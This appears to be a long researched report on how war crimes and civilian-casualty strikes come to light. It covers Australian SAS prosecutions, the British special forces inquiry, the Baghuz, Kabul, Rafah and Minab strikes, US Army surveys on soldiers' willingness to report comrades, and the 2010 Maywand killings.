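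The Australian Broadcasting Corporation showed helmet-camera footage of the shooting in March 2020, eight months before Brereton's findings appeared, and the defence minister referred the case to the police. Prosecutors allege that the video shows Oliver Schulz, an SAS trooper, shooting Mohammad three times as he lay on his back with his hands and knees raised. Police arrested Schulz in March 2023 and charged him with the war crime of murder, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. He was the first Australian soldier to face that charge under domestic law.

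A magistrate committed Schulz for trial in August 2025, after criticising prosecutors for delays, RNZ (2025) reports. He pleaded not guilty on 3 October 2025. At that hearing a prosecutor said the trial was unlikely to begin before 2027, according to *Australian Accused of Afghanistan War Crime Pleads Not Guilty* (2025). AAP's *War crimes trial could be years away for ex-SAS soldier* explains that neither side had yet seen all the evidence because the government was still deciding what it could release without harming national security. A jury trial in 2027 would come 15 years after the filmed shooting.

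### Ben Roberts-Smith

Ben Roberts-Smith, a former SAS corporal, holds the Victoria Cross, Australia's highest award for bravery. In 2018 three newspapers published articles accusing him of murdering prisoners, and he sued them for defamation. He lost in June 2023, when Justice Anthony Besanko of the Federal Court found that the main allegations were substantially true on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. An appeal court upheld the judgment in May 2025, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that September.

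The judgment was not a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Roberts-Smith had not yet been charged. Police arrested him at Sydney Airport on 7 April 2026. WTOP News' *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026) lists two counts of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting it. One of the murder counts alleges that he committed the crime jointly with someone else, according to Dawn's *Australian soldier charged with war crimes to stay in jail* (2026).

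The charges only partly match what the civil court found:

| Place and date | Civil findings, 2023 | Criminal charges, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kakarak, 12 April 2009 | He shot one prisoner and ordered a soldier to shoot another | Murder; aiding or abetting murder |
| Darwan, 11 September 2012 | He kicked a handcuffed prisoner off a cliff and was party to his shooting | Aiding or abetting murder |
| Chinartu, 12 October 2012 | He had a prisoner shot by an Afghan partner force | None |
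| Syahchow, 20 October 2012 | Not proved | Murder; aiding or abetting murder |

The newspapers failed to prove the Syahchow allegation after a soldier at the centre of it declined to testify for fear of incriminating himself. Prosecutors will have to prove it to a higher standard. The SAS veterans' association has warned that some of its members may have to give evidence against former comrades.

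Prosecutors allege methods similar to those Brereton described. Meta.mk's *Пет обвиненија за убиство, австралискиот војник Бен Робертс-Смит се суди*, a Macedonian summary of BBC reporting, says they accuse Roberts-Smith of ordering junior soldiers to kill as part of blooding. They also allege that a radio was planted beside the body at Darwan, and that he threw a grenade after a killing to make it look like combat.

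Roberts-Smith's lawyers argued in the defamation case that the killings either were lawful acts of combat or never happened, according to Report's *Top Australian soldier charged with war crimes to remain in jail* (2026). Roberts-Smith told a Sydney radio host, "I didn't bloody murder anyone," in an interview broadcast on 22 October 2026, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026).

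### The British inquiry

In Britain the suspicions reached much more senior officers. A public inquiry led by Lord Justice Haddon-Cave, announced in December 2022, is examining whether British special forces murdered Afghans during night raids between 2010 and 2013, and whether anyone covered it up. In December 2025 it published evidence from a former senior officer at special forces headquarters, identified only as N1466.

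N1466 said he became alarmed in early 2011 when he read the official reports of raids by one SAS unit. The reports showed far more people killed than weapons recovered, and he did not believe the explanation that detainees had repeatedly reached for hidden weapons. He took his concerns to the director of special forces. According to N1466, the director ordered a review of the unit's tactics instead of telling the military police, which N1466 considered a deliberate attempt to suppress the matter. N1466 went to the military police himself in 2015, and told the inquiry he regretted not going sooner.

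His evidence is one witness's account, and Haddon-Cave had made no findings on it by the end of 2025. If it is accurate, it weakens Brereton's argument that murder by elite soldiers was too hard to imagine, because a British staff officer suspected such murders from routine paperwork while the Australian killings were still going on. However, a patrol can make the ratio that alarmed him look normal by planting a pistol beside each body.

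## When have recordings contradicted the official account of a strike?

Recordings contradicted the official account of attacks that killed civilians at Baghuz in Syria (2019), Kabul (2021), Rafah in Gaza (2025) and Minab in Iran (2026). In Kabul and Rafah, outsiders held the decisive footage, and the militaries responsible corrected their accounts within days of a newspaper publishing it. The American military held the Baghuz footage and did not acknowledge the strike for more than two and a half years. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab attack by mid-October 2026, although some Pentagon staff had known within hours.

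### Baghuz, March 2019

On 18 March 2019 an American jet bombed a crowd on a river bank at Baghuz, where Islamic State was making its last stand in Syria. Task Force 9, the secret special operations unit that called in the attack, also made the only immediate assessment of it. The unit recorded the bombing as self-defence on behalf of Syrian allies and judged it lawful because it had killed only a few civilians. The military did not announce the strike, and according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), it was missing from the official count of 22 civilian deaths for 2019.

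A drone with a high-definition camera had been filming the same ground for the air operations centre in Qatar. Its footage showed two or three armed men, who did not appear to be fighting, near a large group of women and children. The jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on them, and five minutes later two 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors. "We just dropped on 50 women and children," an analyst typed in the centre's chat. The officer who ordered the strike had been watching a lower-quality feed from another drone and had seen no civilians. His unit was so secretive that the staff in Qatar did not know he was about to attack, and Central Command said he did not know the better drone was there.

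The Air Force therefore had the footage within minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, the lawyer on duty in Qatar, ordered the crews to preserve it and reported a possible war crime to his superiors. He also warned them that the task force seemed to be adding details to the strike log to justify its claim of self-defence. When they did nothing, he went to the Air Force's criminal investigators, and a major there replied that agents probably would not look into it. In August 2019 he complained to the Department of Defense Inspector General. This is almost certainly the first of the two hotline complaints described earlier.

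A team in the inspector general's office interviewed Korsak, watched the footage and called his allegation "extremely credible". Gene Tate, one of its members, could not find the video from the task force's own drone. He received two versions of the unit's casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer wrote that a violation may have taken place. Someone had removed that opinion from the copy from Central Command. Tate told The New York Times that a supervisor never signed a memo alerting the authorities, that editors cut Baghuz from the team's report, and that the office forced him out in October 2020 after he criticised its leaders. The office disputed this, saying it had promptly informed Central Command and had notified criminal investigators in October 2020, 14 months after Korsak's complaint.

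Tate and Korsak both wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee. In November 2021, the newspaper published its investigation, based on confidential documents and interviews. Central Command then acknowledged the strike and said it had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 others whose status was unclear.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed General Michael Garrett to review the case, and Garrett's team read 124 documents and watched 29 hours of video. Garrett concluded in the U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022) that the ground commander had not violated the law of war. The commander had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the strike area, and Garrett held that he should be judged under the law on what he knew at the time. Garrett criticised missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork, which had kept the incident out of reports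 to Congress, but found no evidence that anyone had tried to hide it. The military disciplined nobody, according to VOA's *Review Finds US Troops Didn't Violate Law in Syria Airstrike*. Austin told commanders in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022) that delays can make the military seem not to care about civilian deaths.

Garrett applied the right legal test to the commander, who can be innocent even if the strike was a disaster. His findings on the aftermath are less convincing. He called Korsak's complaint unsubstantiated, but the inspector general's evaluators had already found it credible enough to report. His casualty figures are also hard to check. He counted 52 enemy fighters and four civilians killed, 24 fewer deaths than Central Command had announced six months earlier. Human Rights Watch's *US: Flawed Military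 Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2022) argues that the military apparently counted every adult man as a fighter, and finds no sign that the reviewers spoke to anyone outside the military. Garrett's full report, which may answer these objections, is classified.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a car in a family's courtyard. Officials said the strike had destroyed a vehicle loaded with explosives and prevented another attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike".

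The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

American drones had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours, and the people watching thought the containers he loaded into it were explosives. A security camera at his office showed him and his colleagues filling containers with water. The military held the drone video, and Ahmadi's employer held the office footage.

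The office footage came out first. On 10 September, The New York Times used it, along with interviews and an examination of the courtyard, to challenge the official account. On 17 September, the head of Central Command called the strike a tragic mistake and apologised. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* describes how reporters investigated this strike and the one at Baghuz.

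An Air Force review that autumn found no violation of the law of war and, according to VOA, no misconduct or negligence. It blamed poor communication and failures in identifying and confirming the target. The reviewing general said a child was visible on the drone video two minutes before the launch but was easy to miss in real time. The military punished nobody. By May 2022 the family had not received the compensation the United States had promised.

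*Newly Declassified Video Shows U.S. Killing of 10 Civilians in Drone Strike* explains that the public saw the drone video only in January 2022, after the newspaper sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. IORW, a research project on remote warfare at Utrecht University, notes that the military released about 25 minutes of some eight hours of footage. Viewers can see the minutes around the strike, but not how the watchers persuaded themselves to strike over the course of a day.

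### Rafah, March 2025

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers in Rafah, southern Gaza, fired on ambulances and a fire engine that had come to help an earlier ambulance crew. The soldiers killed 15 people that morning: eight medics of the Palestine Red Crescent, six civil defence workers and a United Nations employee. Troops buried the bodies in the sand and crushed and buried the vehicles. Aid workers dug up most of the bodies a week later.

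The Israeli army said that the vehicles had approached suspiciously, without headlights or emergency signals, and that its troops had killed nine militants.

Rifaat Radwan, one of the dead medics, had been filming on his phone from inside the convoy. His video showed clearly marked vehicles with their headlights and emergency lights on, followed by several minutes of gunfire. The soldiers buried the phone with him, evidently unaware of it. The people who recovered his body found it, and the Red Crescent's leaders said they had given the video to the UN Security Council.

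The New York Times obtained the video from a diplomat and published it on 4 April. The next day an Israeli military official said the claim about the lights was mistaken and had come from the soldiers involved. Munther Abed, a medic who survived, had also said the lights were on, but the army changed its account only after the video appeared.

The army published the results of its inquiry on 20 April. The inquiry found professional failures and breaches of orders. The army dismissed the unit's deputy commander for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded a brigade commander. The inquiry still maintained that six of the dead were Hamas members and that the soldiers had sincerely believed they were in danger, partly because the deputy commander could not see well at night. The Red Crescent rejected these findings. The video proves that the lights were on, but not what the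 deputy commander saw from his position. It makes his explanation much harder to believe, however, because flashing lights are easier to see in the dark.

### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once belonged to it. American officials at first said only that they were investigating. In *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Stewart and Ali quote the White House press secretary as saying that Iran, not the United States, targets children. President Trump then blamed Iran for the strike.

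In early March, journalists authenticated a video from Minab that showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the compound beside the school. Among the countries at war, only the United States was known to have Tomahawks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) includes a US Navy photograph of a destroyer firing one on the day of the strike. Commercially available satellite images also show that walls and entrances separated the school from the compound by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and playground markings by 2018.

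The Pentagon held the records that could explain the mistake. Officials involved in the internal investigation said some staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A preliminary review had reached the same conclusion by early March, and on 11 March Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described its finding of a "targeting error". Even so, Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

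The officials described several failures. The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to that database. Commanders wanted more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, which left little time for checks. They compiled the target list in Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and reduced hours of preparation to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software failed. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

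*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials think the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. The officials did not claim that a review by those teams would have caught the mistake. Their view is plausible in general but unproven for Minab, where an analyst had already noticed the changes but his notes never reached the people choosing targets.

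Death tolls for Minab vary, and many of the early figures came from Iranian officials whose numbers reporters could not check. An Iranian-American journalist said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that the graves in satellite images did not match the claims. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the most detailed count, from the local prosecutor: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah, gives higher figures in *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, as does Sputnik, a Russian state agency relaying CNN, in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026).

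| Who gave the figure | Reported by | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva | Stewart and Ali, March | Not given | 150 |
| Iranian health officials | Allam, March | Over 165 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian government | Fox News, March | 168 to 180 | Most of the dead |
| Not stated | Turse, March | At least 175 | Not given |
| Prosecutor in Minab | DeCamp, October, from an April statement | 156 | 120 |
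| CNN | Sputnik, July | Over 170 | Not given |
| Bloomberg's reporters | Los Angeles Times, September | Over 150 | At least 123 |
| President Pezeshkian of Iran | Al-Ahed News | Not given | 168 |

The prosecutor's count, made a month after the strike, is close to the one American reporters reached later, so a total slightly above 150 seems most likely. Pezeshkian's figure of 168 children equals an early Iranian figure for all the dead, and he may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

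In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch has called for a war crimes investigation, and Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. American officials still describe a chain of errors. Both sides accept that the Pentagon had outdated information, but they disagree about whether relying on it was careless or reckless, and only recklessness could make the strike a war crime.

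Reports conflict on the state of the Pentagon's own investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* and Sputnik repeat CNN's report that the Pentagon had delayed part of the work for months. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers told colleagues in October that the report would not appear before the November elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, but this would help little if the Pentagon could keep saying that the investigation was not complete.

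### What a recording can and cannot prove

A recording can show what happened even when witnesses are afraid to speak. The SEALs who accused Edward Gallagher feared for their careers. Anyone who watched Radwan's video could see the lights. Once the Red Crescent had the video, it could make copies, so no single official could suppress it.

But whoever holds the only copy of a recording decides who sees it. Task Force 9's drone video was missing when Tate looked for it, and many systems record over old footage unless someone orders it saved. Korsak's order to preserve the evidence therefore mattered even though his superiors ignored his report. Classifying footage can be as effective as deleting it at keeping outsiders from checking the official account. Officials can also release only a small part, as they did with the Kabul footage.

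People also misread recordings. The drone watchers in Kabul were looking for a bomber, so they mistook water containers for explosives, and eight hours of video only reinforced the mistake. At Baghuz, the officer who ordered the strike saw no civilians on a low-quality feed, while analysts in Qatar saw dozens on a better one. A crew's footage may therefore support its account only because the camera did not capture what the crew missed. Recordings can also show a staged scene, as the Australian photographs of planted weapons did.

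Even a clear recording shows what happened better than it shows what the attacker knew. The Abu Ghraib photographs identified the guards but not the interrogators who had encouraged them. Lawmakers who watched the video of the second boat strike disagreed about whether the two survivors still posed a threat. At Minab, the missile video disproved Trump's claim that Iran was responsible, but investigators need the target file, the chat messages and the names of those who approved the strike to judge whether anyone was reckless. Some of this evidence could survive in AI agents' logs, if armed forces keep them. Without such records, an attacker can usually claim he made an honest mistake, and the footage alone will seldom prove him wrong.

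### Did any record inside the system matter first?

In none of the four cases did a record held by the military change its public account before outsiders had evidence of their own.

Baghuz is the clearest failure because the footage worked as a safeguard should. It alarmed the people watching, gave Korsak grounds to report, and later persuaded the inspector general's team. But each of them had to pass the case to someone who could decline to act, and the military acknowledged the strike only when reporters sent it their findings.

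The Kabul case is less clear-cut, because the military might eventually have corrected itself. Central Command began looking into civilian deaths almost at once, and documents released in 2023 show that its analysts concluded within hours that the missile had killed children. But Milley defended the strike three days after it happened, and the apology came a week after the newspaper published its findings.

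In Rafah, the Israeli army relied on its soldiers' account until a recording on a dead man's phone contradicted it. The internal finding on the Minab strike led Palantir to add checks to Maven for outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the checks have already caught anomalies. They may save lives, but they did not lead the government to admit what it knew.

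These four cases cannot show how often a military's own records lead it to correct an error, because errors that are corrected quickly do not become scandals. The Pentagon does admit some civilian deaths without a leaked video. According to Human Rights Watch, its report to Congress for 2025 acknowledged more than 150 civilian deaths in three strikes on Yemen, including 80 at a port and 68 at a detention centre for migrants. But officials in Yemen had announced large death tolls from both places within days, so the military was confirming deaths already reported. A fairer test would be a strike that no outsider had noticed and that the military disclosed because of its own footage.

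## How many soldiers say they would report a comrade?

Fewer than half of the American soldiers the Army surveyed in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 said they would report a member of their unit for killing or injuring an innocent civilian. In one brigade, the share rose from 42 per cent before a course in battlefield ethics to 64 per cent after it. The soldiers answered anonymously, so nobody could compare their answers with what they later did.

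### Iraq, 2006

The Army regularly sent a Mental Health Advisory Team to Iraq to survey deployed troops. In 2006 General George Casey, the American commander there, asked for an assessment of his force's ethics as well. *Engaged Leadership* (Warner, 2011), an essay by an Army doctor, calls it the first systematic assessment of battlefield ethics in a combat zone since the Second World War. Between 28 August and 3 October, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered the survey. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, so the results describe troops under heavy strain, not the whole force.

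One item read, "I would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant." Soldiers marked their agreement on a five-point scale, and the Army counted those who agreed or strongly agreed. Some of the others will have chosen the middle of the scale, so they did not all say they would keep quiet.

Published figures for the soldiers differ. When the Pentagon released the results in May 2007, news reports, including one by Type Investigations (2007), gave 55 per cent for soldiers and 40 per cent for marines. But *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), a study in The Lancet, gives 581 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 44 per cent. The Army's next report gives 45.5 per cent after statistical adjustment. The lower figures are probably right, since both later publications used the survey data. If so, soldiers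 were only slightly more willing to report than marines.

The seriousness of the offence made little difference. Forty-four per cent of soldiers said they would report a comrade for a killing or injury, and 37 per cent said they would report one for not following general orders, which cover such things as drinking alcohol. The gap should have been much wider if soldiers had mainly weighed the harm done. Many seem to have been answering the broader question of whether they would report a comrade at all.

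Combat exposure and anger were associated with worse treatment of civilians. Warner notes that soldiers who had seen more combat reported more mistreatment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* quotes The New York Times' summary that repeated and extended tours "escalate anger" and make troops more likely to lash out at civilians. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

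Those findings are about mistreatment rather than reporting. The closest evidence on reporting is from the 2007 survey, in which soldiers who had been in Iraq longer were less willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. The units most likely to commit crimes may therefore also have the soldiers least willing to report them.

### Iraq, 2007

The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) describes a similar survey of 2,279 soldiers the following autumn. After adjustment for sex, rank and months deployed, the share of soldiers willing to report a killing or injury fell from 45.5 to 41.2 per cent between the two years, and the share willing to report theft from a civilian fell from 38.9 to 34.8 per cent. The team judged both changes too large to be due to chance. Willingness to report the other four offences also fell slightly, but by amounts that chance could explain.

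More soldiers than in 2006 thought their ethics training was adequate, and unit morale had risen sharply. The team was not surprised that soldiers remained reluctant to report comrades, which it attributed to the bonds that form during a deployment. The team did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the closeness that commanders want in their units also discourages reporting.

Local medical staff and commanders chose the companies and soldiers for the survey by availability rather than at random. The ethics questions were also new, and nobody had validated them, so there were no norms for interpreting the answers. Both weaknesses affected the two years about equally, so the comparison between years is more reliable than either year's percentage.

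### An ethics course in one brigade

Major General Rick Lynch, who commanded a division in central Iraq, responded to the 2007 results by ordering ethics training for all his soldiers. Between 11 December 2007 and 30 January 2008, each leader taught his immediate subordinates, who then taught theirs, down to the smallest units. The 60- to 90-minute sessions used film clips, including the village scenes in *Platoon*, to start a scripted discussion. In the part on reporting, leaders explained that an investigation after a fight looks for wrongdoing but can also reassure soldiers that they acted properly.

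Warner and colleagues studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The "before" figures come from 397 of its members who took part in the 2007 survey, three or four months into a 15-month deployment. Three to four months after the training, they chose 500 soldiers at random using the last digits of their social security numbers, and 421 agreed to answer. The soldiers sealed their forms in envelopes and put them in a locked box that only the investigators could open.

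The table shows the percentage who agreed that they would report a unit member for each offence, without the adjustments described above.

| Offence | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 | All soldiers surveyed, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44 | 41 | 42 | 64 |
| Mistreating a non-combatant | 36 | 34 | 36 | 59 |
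| Stealing from a non-combatant | 38 | 34 | 37 | 62 |
| Needlessly destroying private property | 31 | 30 | 33 | 59 |
| Violating the rules of engagement | 36 | 35 | 37 | 62 |
| Not following general orders | 37 | 35 | 39 | 61 |

Soldiers also reported behaving better. The share who admitted needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian fell from 8.6 to 2.9 per cent. Fewer admitted hitting or kicking a civilian, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

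These results do not prove that the training worked. The whole division took the course, so the study had no untrained brigade for comparison. The two samples contained different people, and the forms were anonymous, so the researchers could not track individuals from one survey to the next. The surveys were about seven months apart, and anything else that happened to the brigade in that time could have changed the answers.

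Warner and colleagues reply that time alone should have lowered willingness to report, since soldiers in the 2007 survey became less willing as their tours went on. This is a fair point, though the same survey found that misconduct eased in the last four months of a deployment, and the second questionnaire was given close to that stage. Still, the increase of more than 20 points for every offence is hard to explain by timing alone.

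A more serious objection is that the soldiers may have been giving the answer the Army wanted, which their own leaders had recently told them. The forms also asked for opinions of the course, and more than half agreed with every one of nine statements about it, including that it gave the impression that all soldiers were committing violations. Some may simply have been ticking "agree", though not on every question, since only about a quarter approved of torture. The study is better evidence that soldiers knew the rule after the course than that they would follow it, and even then 150 of the 421 did not say they would report a killing.

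### Refusing orders, 2025

The University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab asked 818 active-duty American service members about unlawful orders and released the first results in August 2025. The main finding is the title of Carpenter and Santoso (2025), *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*. The College Fix, a conservative student publication, reports in *Taking cue from congressional Dems, UMass scholars ponder legality of Trump military* that only 9 per cent said they would obey any order. The poll drew wider attention that November, after the six members of Congress released their video.

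The researchers also asked an open-ended question about what sort of order respondents would disobey. Just over 40 per cent gave a specific example, as Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) reports. Harming civilians was the most common, at 26 per cent, and another 15 per cent named acts such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops. These answers are more informative than a tick beside a statement because respondents had to think of the crime themselves. The 74 per cent who did not mention harming civilians named something else or gave a general answer, such as that they would disobey anything illegal, but they did not say they would harm civilians.

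A random sample of 818 would probably give a result within about three and a half points of the true figure. But outside researchers cannot usually draw names at random from military personnel records, and troops who agree to answer a university's questions about illegal orders may be unusually interested in the subject, so the 80 per cent is a rough guide to what American troops believe. It also measures whether they recognise a duty. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says that whether they would actually disobey is "a murkier question".

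The Iraq surveys were about soldiers in a war zone informing on a comrade, while the 2025 poll was about refusing a superior, so the two sets of figures don't show that American troops had become much more conscientious since 2006. Someone can be sure he would never shoot a prisoner and equally sure he would never turn in a friend who did, which is roughly how Private Hall behaved at the farm.

### Who sets the norm in a unit

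*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), examines how fighters come to accept limits on violence. Over two years, the ICRC and six scholars compiled eight case studies in five countries, covering two state armed forces and several kinds of armed group. They asked about restraint instead of war crimes partly because fighters talk more easily about their good behaviour than their bad, according to an ICRC blog post (2018). The study therefore gives more evidence on why soldiers hold back than on whether they report comrades who do not.

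Its main conclusion is that teaching the law alone influences behaviour less than teaching it together with the values behind it. The researchers found that socialisation, the process by which a group's members come to accept its rules, determines whether soldiers follow those rules in battle. Formal training and the opinions of the people a soldier serves with both influence that process.

The study surveyed more than 400 Australian soldiers. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that officers paid more attention than enlisted soldiers to both a legal assessment and the views of their unit. The two together influenced officers most. According to Brereton, influence from within the unit worked in the other direction in the Australian special forces, through the patrol commanders whom junior troopers admired.

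This may be why Warner and colleagues credit the leaders, not the film clips, for the change in the American brigade. A squad leader who tells his men that he expects them to report a killing is also telling them that he won't hold the report against them. A military lawyer can teach them the same rule but can't make that promise on the squad leader's behalf.

### From an answer to a report

Anonymity makes soldiers' survey answers franker. Warner and colleagues cite evidence that soldiers disclose mental health problems much more readily on anonymous forms than in screening that identifies them. Anonymity is probably also why so many soldiers admitted that they would not do something the rules required. Ticking "agree" on an anonymous form carries no risk, but soldiers who actually report a comrade usually give their names or are identified later. Joseph Darby was identified after he reported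 the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and he could not safely return to his home town.

The question also leaves out most of what makes reporting difficult. It describes the victim as innocent, so the soldier does not have to wonder whether the dead man was armed or whether someone put a weapon beside him. It doesn't specify who will receive the report. It also refers only to "a unit member", so a soldier may picture a stranger from another platoon when he answers, and later have to accuse a friend who saved his life.

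Surveys could also understate some soldiers' willingness to report. A soldier who answers that he doubts he would inform on anyone may change his mind when he sees a child shot. Darby hesitated for weeks, and it is hard to guess how he would have answered a survey beforehand.

The brigade survey included seven questions about conduct, but none asked whether soldiers who had witnessed mistreatment had reported it. That question would have been more useful than all the hypothetical ones. Before the training, 34 of the 397 soldiers said they had seen a comrade brutalise or mistreat a civilian, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so. If the sample was typical, about 300 people in the brigade had seen such mistreatment in the first few months, though several of them may have watched the same incident, and some of the mistreatment may have fallen short of a war crime.

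Few service members are publicly known to have reported comrades. They include Hugh Thompson, Darby and the SEALs of Alpha Platoon. GAO's incomplete count of 47 allegations covers later years than the Iraq surveys. Dividing any of these numbers by the survey percentages would be meaningless, because nobody knows how many soldiers witnessed a crime, and a report that a captain handled properly may never have become public.

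If each of seven soldiers who watched their sergeant kill a prisoner had a 44 per cent chance of reporting it, and each decided alone, the chance that all seven would stay silent would be less than 2 per cent. Yet Brereton found that Australian patrols kept such killings quiet for years. Some of those men would probably have said in an anonymous survey that they would report a comrade. On patrol they decided together, agreeing on a cover story before anyone questioned them.

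## Why does reporting fail when superiors are implicated?

An officer who would suffer from an investigation can usually prevent one by not acting on the report. But officers with nothing to hide also lose reports, and offices outside the chain of command sometimes hand reports back to it. All three failures happened in Maywand, a district of southern Afghanistan where American soldiers murdered three civilians between January and May 2010. Villagers, a soldier's father and members of the soldiers' platoon gave warnings before the Army arrested anyone.

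### Six causes

Six separate causes account for most of the failures from My Lai to Baghuz:

- The person who receives the report is a suspect. At My Lai, Major Watke took the pilot's accusation to Lieutenant Colonel Barker, who commanded the troops doing the killing.
- The recipient would share the blame for his unit's record. If the SEALs' account is right, their platoon's officer heard about the stabbing that night and did nothing.
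- The recipient rewrites the report before passing it on. Colonel Henderson's written findings on My Lai left out the pilot altogether.
- The investigator asks too narrow a question. Australian officers who assessed Afghan complaints generally looked for evidence to refute them.
- The witness fears reprisal. Joseph Darby kept the Abu Ghraib photographs for weeks and then tried to hand them over anonymously.
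- The separate channel returns the matter to the command. The Pentagon's inspector general sent what was almost certainly the complaint about Baghuz back to Central Command after one day.

These causes need different remedies, and fixing one is little use if the other remains. A witness needs protection from reprisal so that he is not too frightened to speak, and an independent recipient so that his report does not go to the killer.

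### Maywand

By the winter of 2009–10 the Army's 5th Stryker Brigade had lost many men to roadside bombs and seldom saw the enemy. Staff Sergeant Calvin Gibbs joined one of its platoons in November as a squad leader and began discussing how easy it would be to kill civilians. According to Rolling Stone's *The Kill Team*, which draws on the Army's investigative files, Corporal Jeremy Morlock threw a grenade on 15 January at Gul Mudin, an unarmed boy of about 15 working in a field, and then he and another soldier shot him. They claimed that Mudin had attacked them.

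A village elder accused Morlock on the spot, but the soldiers ignored him. Within days Mudin's uncle and 20 villagers came to the base, where the uncle told Lieutenant Colonel David Abrahams, the battalion's second in command, that children had seen the killing. The battalion had the soldiers interviewed again. Abrahams found "no inconsistencies in their story" and dropped the matter. Soldiers who have agreed on a lie will also be consistent, so he might have learned more by questioning the children.

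On 27 January the platoon shot an unarmed man beside a highway. Captain Matthew Quiggle was furious and ordered Lieutenant Roman Ligsay to search until he found a weapon. One soldier recalled that Ligsay was sure he would lose his job. After an hour, a sergeant took a rifle magazine that Gibbs had hidden in a vehicle and called out that he had found something. Ligsay reported the discovery, which made the shooting look legitimate.

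Specialist Adam Winfield had not taken part in Mudin's killing, but the men involved told him about it and urged him to kill someone himself. On 14 February he told his parents over the internet that the men were planning another murder and had an AK-47 to leave beside the body. He was afraid someone would overhear him on the telephone, so he asked his parents to call the Army. CBS News' *U.S. Soldier Tried to Warn of Civilian Murders* reports that his father, Christopher, a former Marine, made five calls that day.

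Staff Sergeant James Beck took one of the calls while on duty in the operations centre at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, the brigade's home base in Washington state. HeraldNet's *Soldier’s dad reported plot, staff sergeant says* (2011) describes his statement to investigators. Beck confirmed that the soldier's father, Christopher Winfield, had told him about one murder and plans for more. He neither reported nor logged the call, because no standard procedure covered calls about misconduct from "unofficial sources". He advised that the son go to his chain of command, which would look after him. Gibbs was one of the sergeants in that chain, and at least three members of the platoon told investigators that Gibbs had threatened the son directly.

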